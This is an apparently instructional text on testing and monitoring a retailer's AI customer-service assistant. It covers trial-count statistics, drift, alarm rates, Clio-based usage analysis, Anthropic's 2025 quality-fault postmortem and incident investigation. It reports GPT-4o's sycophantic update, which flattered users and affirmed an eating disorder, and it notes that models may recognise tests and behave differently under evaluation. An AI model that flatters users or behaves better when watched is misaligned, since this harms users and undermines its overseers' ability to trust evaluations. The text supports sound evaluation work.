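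A user trial gives the system to a limited number of real people, who bring their own problems and respond in ways a scripted customer would not. This makes a trial the best way to find out before full release whether customers understand the assistant's answers. It is slower than the other methods and can harm participants, so the retailer might require staff to approve every refund during the trial. Participants' opinions are a poor measure of correctness, particularly for a system that tends to agree with people. In 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o after users in a small trial had seemed to like it.

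An outside evaluator can also run any of these tests. Customers and regulators have more reason to believe the result, because the evaluator doesn't share the developers' assumptions or need their approval for a promotion. But the retailer would usually choose and pay the evaluator, and could restrict what they see. An evaluator with access only to the chat window could not compare the assistant's refunds with the payment record. The retailer should give the evaluator test accounts and the relevant logs, and let them report what they were not allowed to examine.

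The retailer would do best to use scenario tests for two of the failures in its register, false claims and refunds, and adversarial tests for the third, leaks. Testing for leaks is also the best use of an outside evaluator's time, because leaks are the most serious failure. Once the assistant has passed these tests, the retailer can run a small user trial.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the retailer runs 300 test conversations and finds no unjustified refunds. The true rate may not be zero, because a rare failure could easily not occur in 300 conversations. But the team can calculate how high the rate could be before a clean result would be surprising.

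If the assistant issues an unjustified refund in a proportion *p* of conversations, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. Therefore

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent, so the assistant could still be paying unjustified refunds in up to 500 of its 50,000 daily conversations. The team needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to the retailer's limit of 0.1 percent, or 50 conversations a day.

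These daily figures depend on the trials resembling the conversations the assistant will have. The team can make them more similar by drawing its 3,000 situations at random from past chats that it kept out of training. The extra customers who plead, threaten or lie are there to provoke failures, so the team should leave them out of the calculation. If only a tenth of conversations concern refunds, 300 failure-free trials of those conversations would give the same limit of 50 a day. But that shortcut works only if the assistant never issues a refund when a customer asks about something else, which the team would have to check.

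A pass mark of zero failures can also reject an acceptable assistant. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half of what the retailer can accept, would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The team could allow one failure instead, but it would then need about 4,750 trials to keep the upper bound at 0.1 percent. It has to choose before testing, because adding 1,750 trials only after seeing one failure in the first 3,000 would give the assistant a second chance to pass.

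Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If the team ran ten fresh tests without improving the assistant, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40 percent. The report should therefore include every attempt. If the team does change the assistant after a failure, it should test the new version on new situations, since the change may have fixed only the situations the team already knew about.

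The team can't rely on random trials for data leaks. By the same calculation, it would need about 300,000 trials without a leak to establish that leaks happen in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. That is as many conversations as the assistant handles in six days. Adversarial tests are a better use of the team's effort, as is an ordinary software test that checks whether the order system refuses requests for another customer's records. If the order system itself enforces that restriction, a mistake by the language model can't make it release those records.

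### Near-duplicate prompts

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, and AI testers can easily break this condition. For example, a team might write 30 scenarios and have a language model produce ten versions of each. The team then has 300 prompts, but if the assistant handles one version of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

In the extreme case, all ten versions of a scenario pass or fail together. The team has then effectively run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3/30, or 10 percent. At that rate, unjustified refunds could occur in 5,000 conversations a day, ten times as many as the team believed.

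Most cases fall somewhere in between. Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household, and they estimate the effective number of independent trials as

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and an *r* of 0.5, 300 prompts count as about 55 trials, and the bound is about 5.5 percent. This is only an approximation for rare failures. If the test finds no failures, the team also can't estimate *r*, because every result is the same. The cautious approach is to count scenarios instead of prompts.

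Rewording is still useful because the assistant may follow a rule when a customer states the problem clearly and break it when they ramble. To test the assistant on different problems, the team also needs to vary the orders, products, policies and customers.

### What tests cannot establish

Even 3,000 independent trials measure performance only under the conditions of the test. The retailer's past chats, for instance, are conversations with human employees. Customers may write differently to a machine, and some will try things they would never try on a person. They will also learn from one another. If someone discovers that a certain story produces a refund and posts it online, a rare event could become common within days.

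The assistant can also give different answers to the same question. If it pays an unjustified refund in one out of 50 runs of a scenario, a single run has a 98 percent chance of missing the fault. The team can estimate the failure rate across all conversations better by running 3,000 different scenarios once each than by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. But if a scenario could cause severe harm, the team should run it many times. About 150 runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant fails in that scenario less than 2 percent of the time.

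The warning from Rao and colleagues about models that recognise a test applies here too. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that some models recognise when they are being tested in some evaluations. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, and the retailer should not assume that its supplier's model recognises tests or behaves differently in them. But if the assistant did behave better during tests, more trials would not help, because they would only give the team a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it is being tested.

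The team can at least remove obvious clues. A customer called Test User 7 who ordered one item for $1.00 looks fake, and so does a conversation that gets straight to the forbidden request. Realistic names, order histories and small talk make the test more like ordinary use. The team could also ask the supplier whether it has seen its model recognise tests, and compare the test results with the model's behaviour in the user trial. None of this can rule out recognition, because a model may detect a clue that nobody noticed and give no sign of it in its answers.

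### How often failures get past testing

There is little systematic data on how often systems pass their tests and then fail. The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed 157 organisations in June for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), part of a series of surveys on AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund. Half said that in the previous year they had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their internal evaluations and then caused a failure for a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once.

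Another 36 percent reported no such failure, 8 percent did not test before release and 6 percent did not track causes closely enough to know. The four groups add up to 100 percent, so the 50 percent is a share of all respondents, although VentureBeat also describes it as a share of those that run evaluations. Excluding the organisations that did not test would raise it to about 54 percent.

In the August survey of 140 respondents, 61 percent of those whose organisations tested before release reported at least one failure of this kind, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Three months later, Kota wrote that VentureBeat's surveys had repeatedly found a figure of roughly 42 to 52 percent, below the August result. Kota also reports that in October, 42 percent of respondents who tested said failures had slipped past testing, and that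 about half of those failures reached customers, which could mean that only about a fifth of those respondents had a failure that affected customers. A drop as steep as 61 to 42 percent in two months seems more likely to come from a change in the questions or the respondents than from a sudden improvement in testing.

The respondents are volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so they may not represent all companies. In the June survey, all of them worked for organisations with at least 100 employees, and 64 percent worked for organisations with fewer than 2,500. They reported their own failures, and nobody checked the reports. Some may not have known about every failure, since 51 percent of organisations in the June survey monitored only whether the agent was running, not whether its answers were correct.

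The surveys also do not measure how often tests miss a fault. An organisation that released 100 features and had one failure counts the same as one whose only feature failed. A failure after a pass also does not always mean the test was bad. The retailer's assistant could meet its limit of 0.1 percent and still pay up to 50 unjustified refunds a day. At that rate, the retailer would have to answer "yes" to VentureBeat's question after one day. The surveys are good evidence that a system can pass a test and still fail in use, but weak evidence of how common such failures are.

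Some respondents seem to have drawn that conclusion. Plumb reports that among organisations using autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of agents' changes to live systems rose from 20 percent in July to 42 percent in August. The two surveys had different respondents, and more of those in August made the final decision on buying AI. But even among these decision-makers, the share that allowed or planned to allow changes without human review fell from 88 to 61 percent.

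### What to put in a test report

Someone who doubts the retailer's result should be able to repeat the test without asking the team how it was done. Kota recommends keeping a record for each way the system could fail. Although Kota had privacy in mind, the fields also work for refunds:

| Field | Example from the refund test |
|---|---|
| State of the data | An order delivered 45 days ago, with a returns period of 30 days |
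| Person and permissions | A logged-in customer who may see only their own orders |
| Trigger | The customer says that an employee promised a refund |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant refuses and offers to pass the request to staff |
| Oracle | The payment system shows no refund |
| Severity | 6 out of 10 |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the help pages and the returns policy |
| Owner | The payments team |
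| Changes that require a new test | A new model, a new reward, an edited returns policy or a higher refund limit |

This is enough to repeat one scenario. A report on all 3,000 trials also needs:

- how the team chose the scenarios, how many were rewordings of others and how often it ran each one
- the model's settings, including any that control how much its answers vary
- the script for the simulated customer or, if another model played the part, that model's version and instructions
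- the pass mark and the date the team set it
- every result, including trials that crashed and earlier attempts at the same test
- the full conversations and the payment records, without real customers' personal details

How the team counts crashes can change the result. If 40 of 3,000 conversations crashed before the assistant reached a decision and the team counted them as passes, it would have only 2,960 real trials. Those 40 may also have been the most complicated cases, where a mistake was more likely.

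The team should keep the conversations because the supplier could withdraw the version of the model that the retailer tested, which would make an exact repeat impossible. Another person could still read the conversations and check the scoring. The retailer should be careful about publishing the scenarios, since they could end up in the training data of a later model and make the test too easy. It can instead give them privately to anyone who needs to check the result.

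Two testers may find different numbers of failures even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose the retailer plans from the start to have an outside evaluator run a fresh set of 3,000 trials, and the evaluator finds one unjustified refund where the retailer's own team found none. If the true failure rate were 0.03 percent, a run of 3,000 trials would have no failures about 41 percent of the time, so the two results are compatible. The combined result is one failure in 6,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 0.08 percent. The assistant would have failed the second run, which allowed no failures, but the combined evidence would still put its failure rate below the 0.1 percent that the retailer decided it could accept.

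## Monitoring the system after release

The retailer releases its assistant after tests put unjustified refunds below the limit of 0.1 percent of conversations. Those tests covered one version of the assistant, one set of questions and one returns policy. Any of these can change after release, so the retailer has to decide what to keep measuring, how large a change it wants to detect and how quickly.

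### Choosing what to watch

Each serious risk in the register needs its own monitor, with a baseline, a threshold and an action that the team agrees on in advance. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues asked for such thresholds, and one found it unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

To catch data leaks, the monitor has to check every conversation. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a leak, staff who read 200 random conversations a day would find one every 500 days on average. A simple program can instead compare the addresses and order numbers in each answer with the logged-in customer's own records, and hold back any answer that doesn't match. It will sometimes hold back a harmless answer, such as one that gives the address of a shop. The baseline for real leaks is zero, so one confirmed case should be enough for the owner to cut off the assistant's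 access to orders.

To catch false claims, staff have to read conversations and compare the answers with the current returns policy. They should get the policy from the department that sets it, because the help pages may be out of date. Customer ratings would be a poor way to monitor the system, for the same reason that they made a poor reward. The release test allowed 10 failures in 1,000 conversations, but that is not aSuitable baseline for all live conversations, because the customer misstated the rule in every test conversation. Few real customers do that, so a 1 percent failure rate across all live conversations would be much worse than 1 percent in the test. The team should either review only conversations in which a customer misstates a rule or measure a new baseline during the user trial.

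When a refund depends only on the delivery date, a program can check every payment against the policy. Refunds that depend on something the customer said, such as that a lamp arrived broken, are harder to check because a person or an AI system has to read the conversation.

These monitors only detect failures on the register, so the retailer also needs ways to learn of problems nobody predicted. Complaints are the cheapest source, but customers tend not to report mistakes in their favour. Rao and colleagues also report that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and that some of those affected may not know they can report a problem. The retailer can therefore use complaints to discover new kinds of failure, but not to estimate reliably how common they are.

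Random review avoids this bias, but it is slow to find rare failures. Staff who review 200 conversations a day would see a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 about once every five days. Usage analysis, in which software groups all conversations by topic, can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation, but it tends to miss rare events.

### The six categories in the NIST study

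The retailer can check its list of monitors against the six categories that Rao and colleagues propose. The right-hand column gives some of the difficulties they found.

| Category | Question for the retailer | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the answers about returns still correct? | Few reliable right answers to compare with, and no settled baselines |
| Operational | Is the assistant available and fast enough? | Logs scattered across several systems |
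| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is anyone tricking it into revealing data? | Systems that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does its use follow the law and the supplier's terms? | Complicated rules, and little checking for breaches of terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Do wrong answers cost some groups more than others? | Incident logs that miss harm spread thinly over many people |

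False claims and unjustified refunds come under functionality, and leaks come under security. The register does not yet cover human factors, but the retailer could monitor them by tracking repeat contacts about the same order.

Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from 23 papers, partly by using three language models to sort the abstracts. They then held the workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for a larger consortium (157). Those figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, revised the categories and applied them to a literature review that had grown to 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

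This method can show what practitioners worry about, but it can't establish which failures are most common or which monitors work. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored, but the difference could also reflect who attended the workshops.

Some of the gaps apply to every category. Practitioners had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, few channels for sharing information about incidents and too few qualified staff. Monitoring also costs money, and participants saw little incentive to report incidents. How often to monitor is one of the most practical questions, and it is still open. The calculations below partly answer it for the retailer.

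### Four kinds of drift

Rao and colleagues list drift among the barriers to monitoring functionality. The word covers several changes that need different monitors, and a team that watches for only one of them can miss the others. For a system like the retailer's, it makes sense to separate four:

| What changes | Example | Signal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The retailer starts selling furniture | Share of conversations by topic, product and language | The same shares at release and in the test set |
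| The users or their purposes | Customers ask which foods are safe for an allergy | Share of conversations outside the documented purpose | The documented purpose, and the share outside it in the first weeks |
| The right answer to the same input | The returns period falls from 30 days to 14 | Error rate when staff mark answers against the current policy | Error rate at release, and the version of the policy that applied |
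| The model or its instructions | The supplier updates the model | Pass rate on a fixed set of questions | Pass rates from repeated runs on the released version |

Changes in inputs are the easiest to detect, because the team can count topics without knowing whether any answer was correct. But a change in inputs isn't always a problem. Questions about late deliveries will increase every December, so after the first year the team should compare each December with the one before. If customers begin asking about products the tests didn't cover, the team should write new scenarios for those products.

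The topics of conversation may stay much the same when the users or their purposes change. If customers discover that they can get a refund by making up a story about a broken lamp, their conversations with the assistant will still be about broken lamps. The team might notice that many accounts use nearly identical wording, or that a few accounts claim far more often than the rest. One workshop participant asked how to document changes in people's behaviour that result from using these systems. A baseline from the first weeks is useful because few customers will have learned any tricks by then.

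A monitor that checks only inputs can't detect when the right answer changes. Customers ask the same question in the same words, and the assistant gives the answer that was correct last week. Someone has to mark recent answers to catch the error, but Rao and colleagues cite research that found such marks are often late, expensive or unavailable. The retailer can also set up an automatic message to the assistant's team whenever someone edits the returns policy or the help pages, which would prompt a new test before customers get many wrong answers.

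Asking the same questions each time reveals when the model has changed, because nothing else in the test has. Suppose the team runs 200 questions every night for 20 nights before release, and the assistant passes between 192 and 197 of them each time. A later score of 180 would be a good reason to call the supplier. Without the repeated runs, the team wouldn't know whether 190 was unusual. The questions should stay the same, but the team has to update the expected answers when the policy changes, or it would mark correct answers as failures.

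The fixed set also helps when several things change at once. If complaints rise in a week with both a sale and a model update, and the nightly score hasn't moved, the update is less likely to be the cause. It could still be the cause if it affected something the 200 questions don't cover.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer uses a second language model to read all 50,000 daily conversations and flag those that seem to contain an unjustified refund. It catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other conversations.

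If the assistant is right at the retailer's limit, 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an unjustified refund, or 50 a day. The detector then produces:

- 50 × 0.90 = 45 true alarms
- 49,950 × 0.02 = 999 false alarms

Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or about 4 percent, are real. The detector also misses five cases a day. False alarms outnumber true ones because harmless conversations are much more common. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 harmless conversations.

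The detector is still useful for finding examples. Staff who read 200 flagged conversations a day would find eight or nine unjustified refunds daily, while reading 200 random ones a day would turn up only one every five days. But they would need more than five days to get through one day's alarms, and they might start to skim after dismissing dozens of false ones in a row.

A better approach is to have the detector read fewer conversations. If the assistant pays a refund in 5,000 of the 50,000 conversations, the payment record shows which ones. Reading only those, the detector would wrongly flag 2 percent of 4,950 conversations, or 99, and about 31 percent of its alarms would be real. This assumes that it judges conversations with refunds at least as accurately as the rest, which may be optimistic because the rest are mostly easy to judge.

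The retailer shouldn't treat the number of alarms as a measure of the failure rate. If the rate of unjustified refunds doubled, the detector reading all conversations would produce 1,088 alarms a day instead of 1,044. A small change in how customers write could have a similar effect, because a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2 to 2.1 percent would add about 50 alarms. Staff have to read randomly chosen conversations to find out whether failures have become more common.

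### How long a random review takes

Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.1 percent and the retailer wants to know if it doubles to 0.2 percent. The team accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the usual approximation for the number of conversations to review is

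*n* ≈ (1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve for the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 8,000.

The normal curve fits such rare events poorly, however, so an exact calculation is better. In 8,000 conversations, the team would expect 8 failures at the old rate. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, it would have to wait for 14 failures before raising an alarm, and it would then notice a doubling only about 73 percent of the time. In 10,000 conversations, the team would expect 10 failures at the old rate and 20 if the rate doubled. If it raised an alarm at 16, the chance of a false alarm would be just under 5 percent and the chance of noticing a doubling about 84 percent. The smallest sample that meets both targets is about 9,100, so 10,000 leaves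 a little room.

At 200 cases a day, the review would take 40 to 50 days. If the rate doubled at the start of a 50-day review, the assistant would pay about 5,000 unjustified refunds before the review ended. At $30 each, those refunds would total $150,000, twice what the retailer had decided to accept over that period.

The team can detect larger changes much sooner. If the rate rose tenfold to 1 percent, the team could set a threshold of two failures in 300 conversations and would have an 80 percent chance of noticing the rise within a day and a half. How often an organisation should monitor therefore depends on the smallest change it needs to detect and how many reviews it can carry out.

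Staff can also draw the sample only from the 5,000 daily conversations in which the assistant paid a refund. The same failures make up 1 percent of that group, and a doubling would raise their share to 2 percent. The team then needs only about 800 to 1,000 reviews, or four to five days. It should still review some conversations of every kind, because failures that nobody has listed could occur anywhere.

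Continuous review again involves repeated tests, which make a false alarm more likely. A team that finishes seven 50-day reviews a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has about a 30 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm. That is probably tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look rather than an automatic shutdown. Checking the running total every day and stopping at the first bad-looking number would produce more false alarms, unless the team used a method designed for daily checks.

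### Usage analysis and privacy

Reading conversations exposes whatever customers put in them, such as an address or why they need a medical product by Friday. Large developers also have far too many conversations for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, uses a language model to study usage without showing the conversations to analysts.

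Clio uses a model to read each conversation and write a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wanted help with, leaving out private details. It then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details, and a final check removes summaries that still contain any. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing and work down to narrower ones.

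Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It identified the right category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing the retailer's 50,000 daily conversations would cost about $24 a day.

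Clio has found problems that reading single conversations would have missed. One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. The company also used Clio to check its detectors, by comparing how often they flagged each group with how concerning a model rated it. The detectors had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct, so someone still has to investigate the disagreements it finds.

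Privacy protection removes some of the detail that a monitor needs. If the retailer discarded every group with fewer than 50 customers, it wouldn't see a new refund trick until the fiftieth customer used it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that Clio is not useful for rare but serious events. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The retailer could similarly give product managers anonymous summaries and reserve full access for the few people who investigate fraud and leaks.

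There is evidence that Clio's protections usually work, but no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system with such a guarantee, called differential privacy. The system uses controlled randomness so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model leaving out names. But it limits how much the results can reveal about something only one or two customers did, so it would not help the retailer find a single leak.

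Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The company found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The researchers had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

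Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, so the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The retailer should ask the monitoring model "Did the assistant make a mistake about returns, or is there nothing to report?" instead of "What mistake did the assistant make?"

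Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published results. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that protections like Clio's can leak private facts. They dispute that Anthropic's audit settles the matter. Until researchers resolve this, the retailer would be wise to treat even summarised conversations as confidential.

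### What each organisation can see

The pilot excluded conversations from business customers, including those that build products on Claude. A retailer that built its assistant on Claude could not rely on such research to find problems with that assistant.

Several organisations may each have part of the evidence. The developer knows when it changed the model and can see whether many customers report the same fault. The host, which runs the model on its servers and may be a separate cloud company, knows about outages and which machine handled each request. The deployer has the conversations, the payments and the complaints. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that each has only partial information, and that a developer may not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors this and shares the results.

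Suppose the retailer's error rate rises on the same day that the host moves its traffic to different servers. The retailer can see which answers were wrong but may not know about the move, while the host knows about the move but can't see the wrong answers. Sharing the logs would help, but they may contain personal data that the retailer can't legally pass on without consent, and a developer's privacy commitments to its business customers can also restrict sharing.

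The retailer should settle as much of this as possible in its contracts. It could ask for advance notice of model changes, a version number with every answer and a contact for reporting sudden drops in quality. In return, it could send the supplier examples of failures that use invented names and orders. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get all of this, which makes its own nightly test more important.

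An organisation could prevent a supplier from changing its model without its knowledge by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own servers. But the developer would then know even less about how the model behaved in use, and as one workshop participant pointed out, nobody can recall such a model after release.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how monitoring failed to identify a cause, although it is the company's own account.

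The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

On 25 August, a separate configuration error began to corrupt some answers. A user who had asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the reply, or an obvious mistake in code. At about the same time (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), engineers changed how Claude selects each word. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug in the software that prepares the model to run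 on Google's chips, and that bug now sometimes made Claude discard the most likely word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. It reversed the configuration error on 2 September. On 4 September, it began to roll out a fix for the misdirected requests, 30 days after they started, and reversed the change in word selection for one model, Haiku 3.5. It reversed the change for another model, Opus 3, on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug. The company declared the incident resolved on 17 September, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

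Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the results were noisy. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the word-selection bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not easily examine the bad answers.

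The misdirected requests would have been hard to detect at first. If Anthropic had sent 200 test questions through the live system while the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, it would have expected fewer than two to reach the wrong server, with about a 20 percent chance that none would. In the worst hour, on 31 August, about 32 would have. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, which would help most with faults that large, and to make its evaluations more sensitive, which matters more for small faults.

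The share of requests also gave a poor idea of how many people the fault affected. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. According to the postmortem, about 30 percent of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Both statements can be true because, even at a constant rate of 0.8 percent, someone who made 45 independent requests would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one going to the wrong server. In practice, the rate rose, and a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Monitoring should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests.

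A business that used Claude would have had trouble finding the cause on its own. The faults were in how Anthropic ran its models, so comparing model versions would not have revealed them. The effect also depended on the host, so two companies could have run the same test on the same model in the same week and reached opposite conclusions. The share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

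Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It had no clear way to match user reports with its recent changes. The retailer could make this easier by plotting daily complaints and test scores on the same timeline as every change to the model, the help pages, the returns policy and the refund tool. However, the retailer could include a change like Anthropic's only if the supplier disclosed it.

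## Investigating incidents and correcting the record

Suppose the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June. On 10 June, the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a lamp. She sends it back 20 days after delivery, the warehouse refuses it and she complains. The retailer could refund her and close the complaint, but that wouldn't fix the fault, and the assistant may have given hundreds of other customers the same answer.

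### The procedure

The team first confirms what happened by reading the conversation and comparing the assistant's answer with the policy that applied that day. Asking the assistant the same question again is a weak check because its answers can vary. Searching the stored conversations is more reliable and also shows how widespread the problem is. In this case, the team finds that the assistant told 400 customers about the 30-day rule after it had ended.

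Next the team contains the fault, which it can do before it knows the cause. It can replace the answers about returns with fixed text from the current policy, without switching off the whole assistant.

The team should preserve the evidence at the same time, before anyone repairs anything. This means copying the conversations, the payment records and the exact versions of the model, its instructions and the help pages, and suspending any automatic deletion of logs. Updating the help pages first could destroy the only proof of what the assistant had been reading.

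To trace the cause, the team compares the date of the first wrong answer with the change history, which lists a model update on 28 May, the new policy on 1 June and a new greeting on 4 June. The wrong answers began on 1 June, so the policy change is the most likely cause, but the timing doesn't prove it. The team therefore rebuilds the assistant as it was in early June and reverses one change at a time. It finds that the assistant reads a stored copy of the help pages, which a program refreshes once a month. On 1 June the program ran a few hours before the other department edited the page.

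The team also has to ask why nobody noticed. In the release test, the tester had changed a help page but then refreshed the stored copy by hand before asking about the new rule. The nightly test still marked "30 days" as correct because nobody had updated the expected answers. If the team investigated only the stored copy, both faults would remain.

The retailer then notifies all 400 customers, including those who never complained, and offers them a remedy, such as honouring the 30 days. It can do this as soon as it knows who is affected, even if it is still looking for the cause. The law may also set a deadline for telling a regulator.

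Finally, the team adds an entry to the register for outdated copies of the help pages. The entry is dated and placed beside the old description, so that a reader can still see what the team believed at release. The team also adds a regression test to the test set, which recreates the past failure to check that it has not come back. The test should fail on the preserved June version and pass on the repaired one, since a test that passes on both does not detect the fault. The team also adds a monitor that compares the stored copy with the live pages every hour.

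Someone who reviews the incident later can often tell from the paperwork whether the team skipped a step:

| Step | Sign that the team skipped it |
|---|---|
| Confirm | The report describes one complaint and gives no count of similar conversations |
| Contain | Wrong answers continue after the team confirmed the fault |
| Preserve | The saved logs begin after the repair |
| Trace | The stated cause is "the model made a mistake", with no date and no change |
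| Notify | Only customers who complained received a remedy |
| Update the register | The newest entry is older than the incident |
| Add a regression test | Nobody has run the test on the faulty version |
| Add a monitor | A customer is again the first to notice when the fault returns |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term user feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and covers the training and the decision to release in much more detail.

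The update combined several changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes measurements of how much each change contributed.

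The company's standard test sets gave generally good results, and so did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

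Users soon found that ChatGPT was praising almost anything. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and ChatGPT wrote affirmations that celebrated hunger.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It was sensible to contain the problem with a quick, partial fix while engineers prepared to restore the old version. Even so, a product with 500 million weekly users ran the faulty version for up to five days.

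OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the A/B results were good.
- Expert testers' impressions would carry more weight.
- Some users could volunteer to try a version before its release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

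Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account explains the failure well, but the intentions it lists are not evidence that later releases were safer.

### What a note on the reward could have prompted

Neither account mentions a written risk note on the new reward signal, so the effect of such a note can only be inferred. A useful note would have addressed the question in the retailer's checklist about customer ratings, which is how the model could earn a high score without doing its job. The obvious answer is that it could agree with users, because people tend to like being agreed with. The note could also have recorded which other signal was limiting that tendency, and that the update would reduce that signal's influence.

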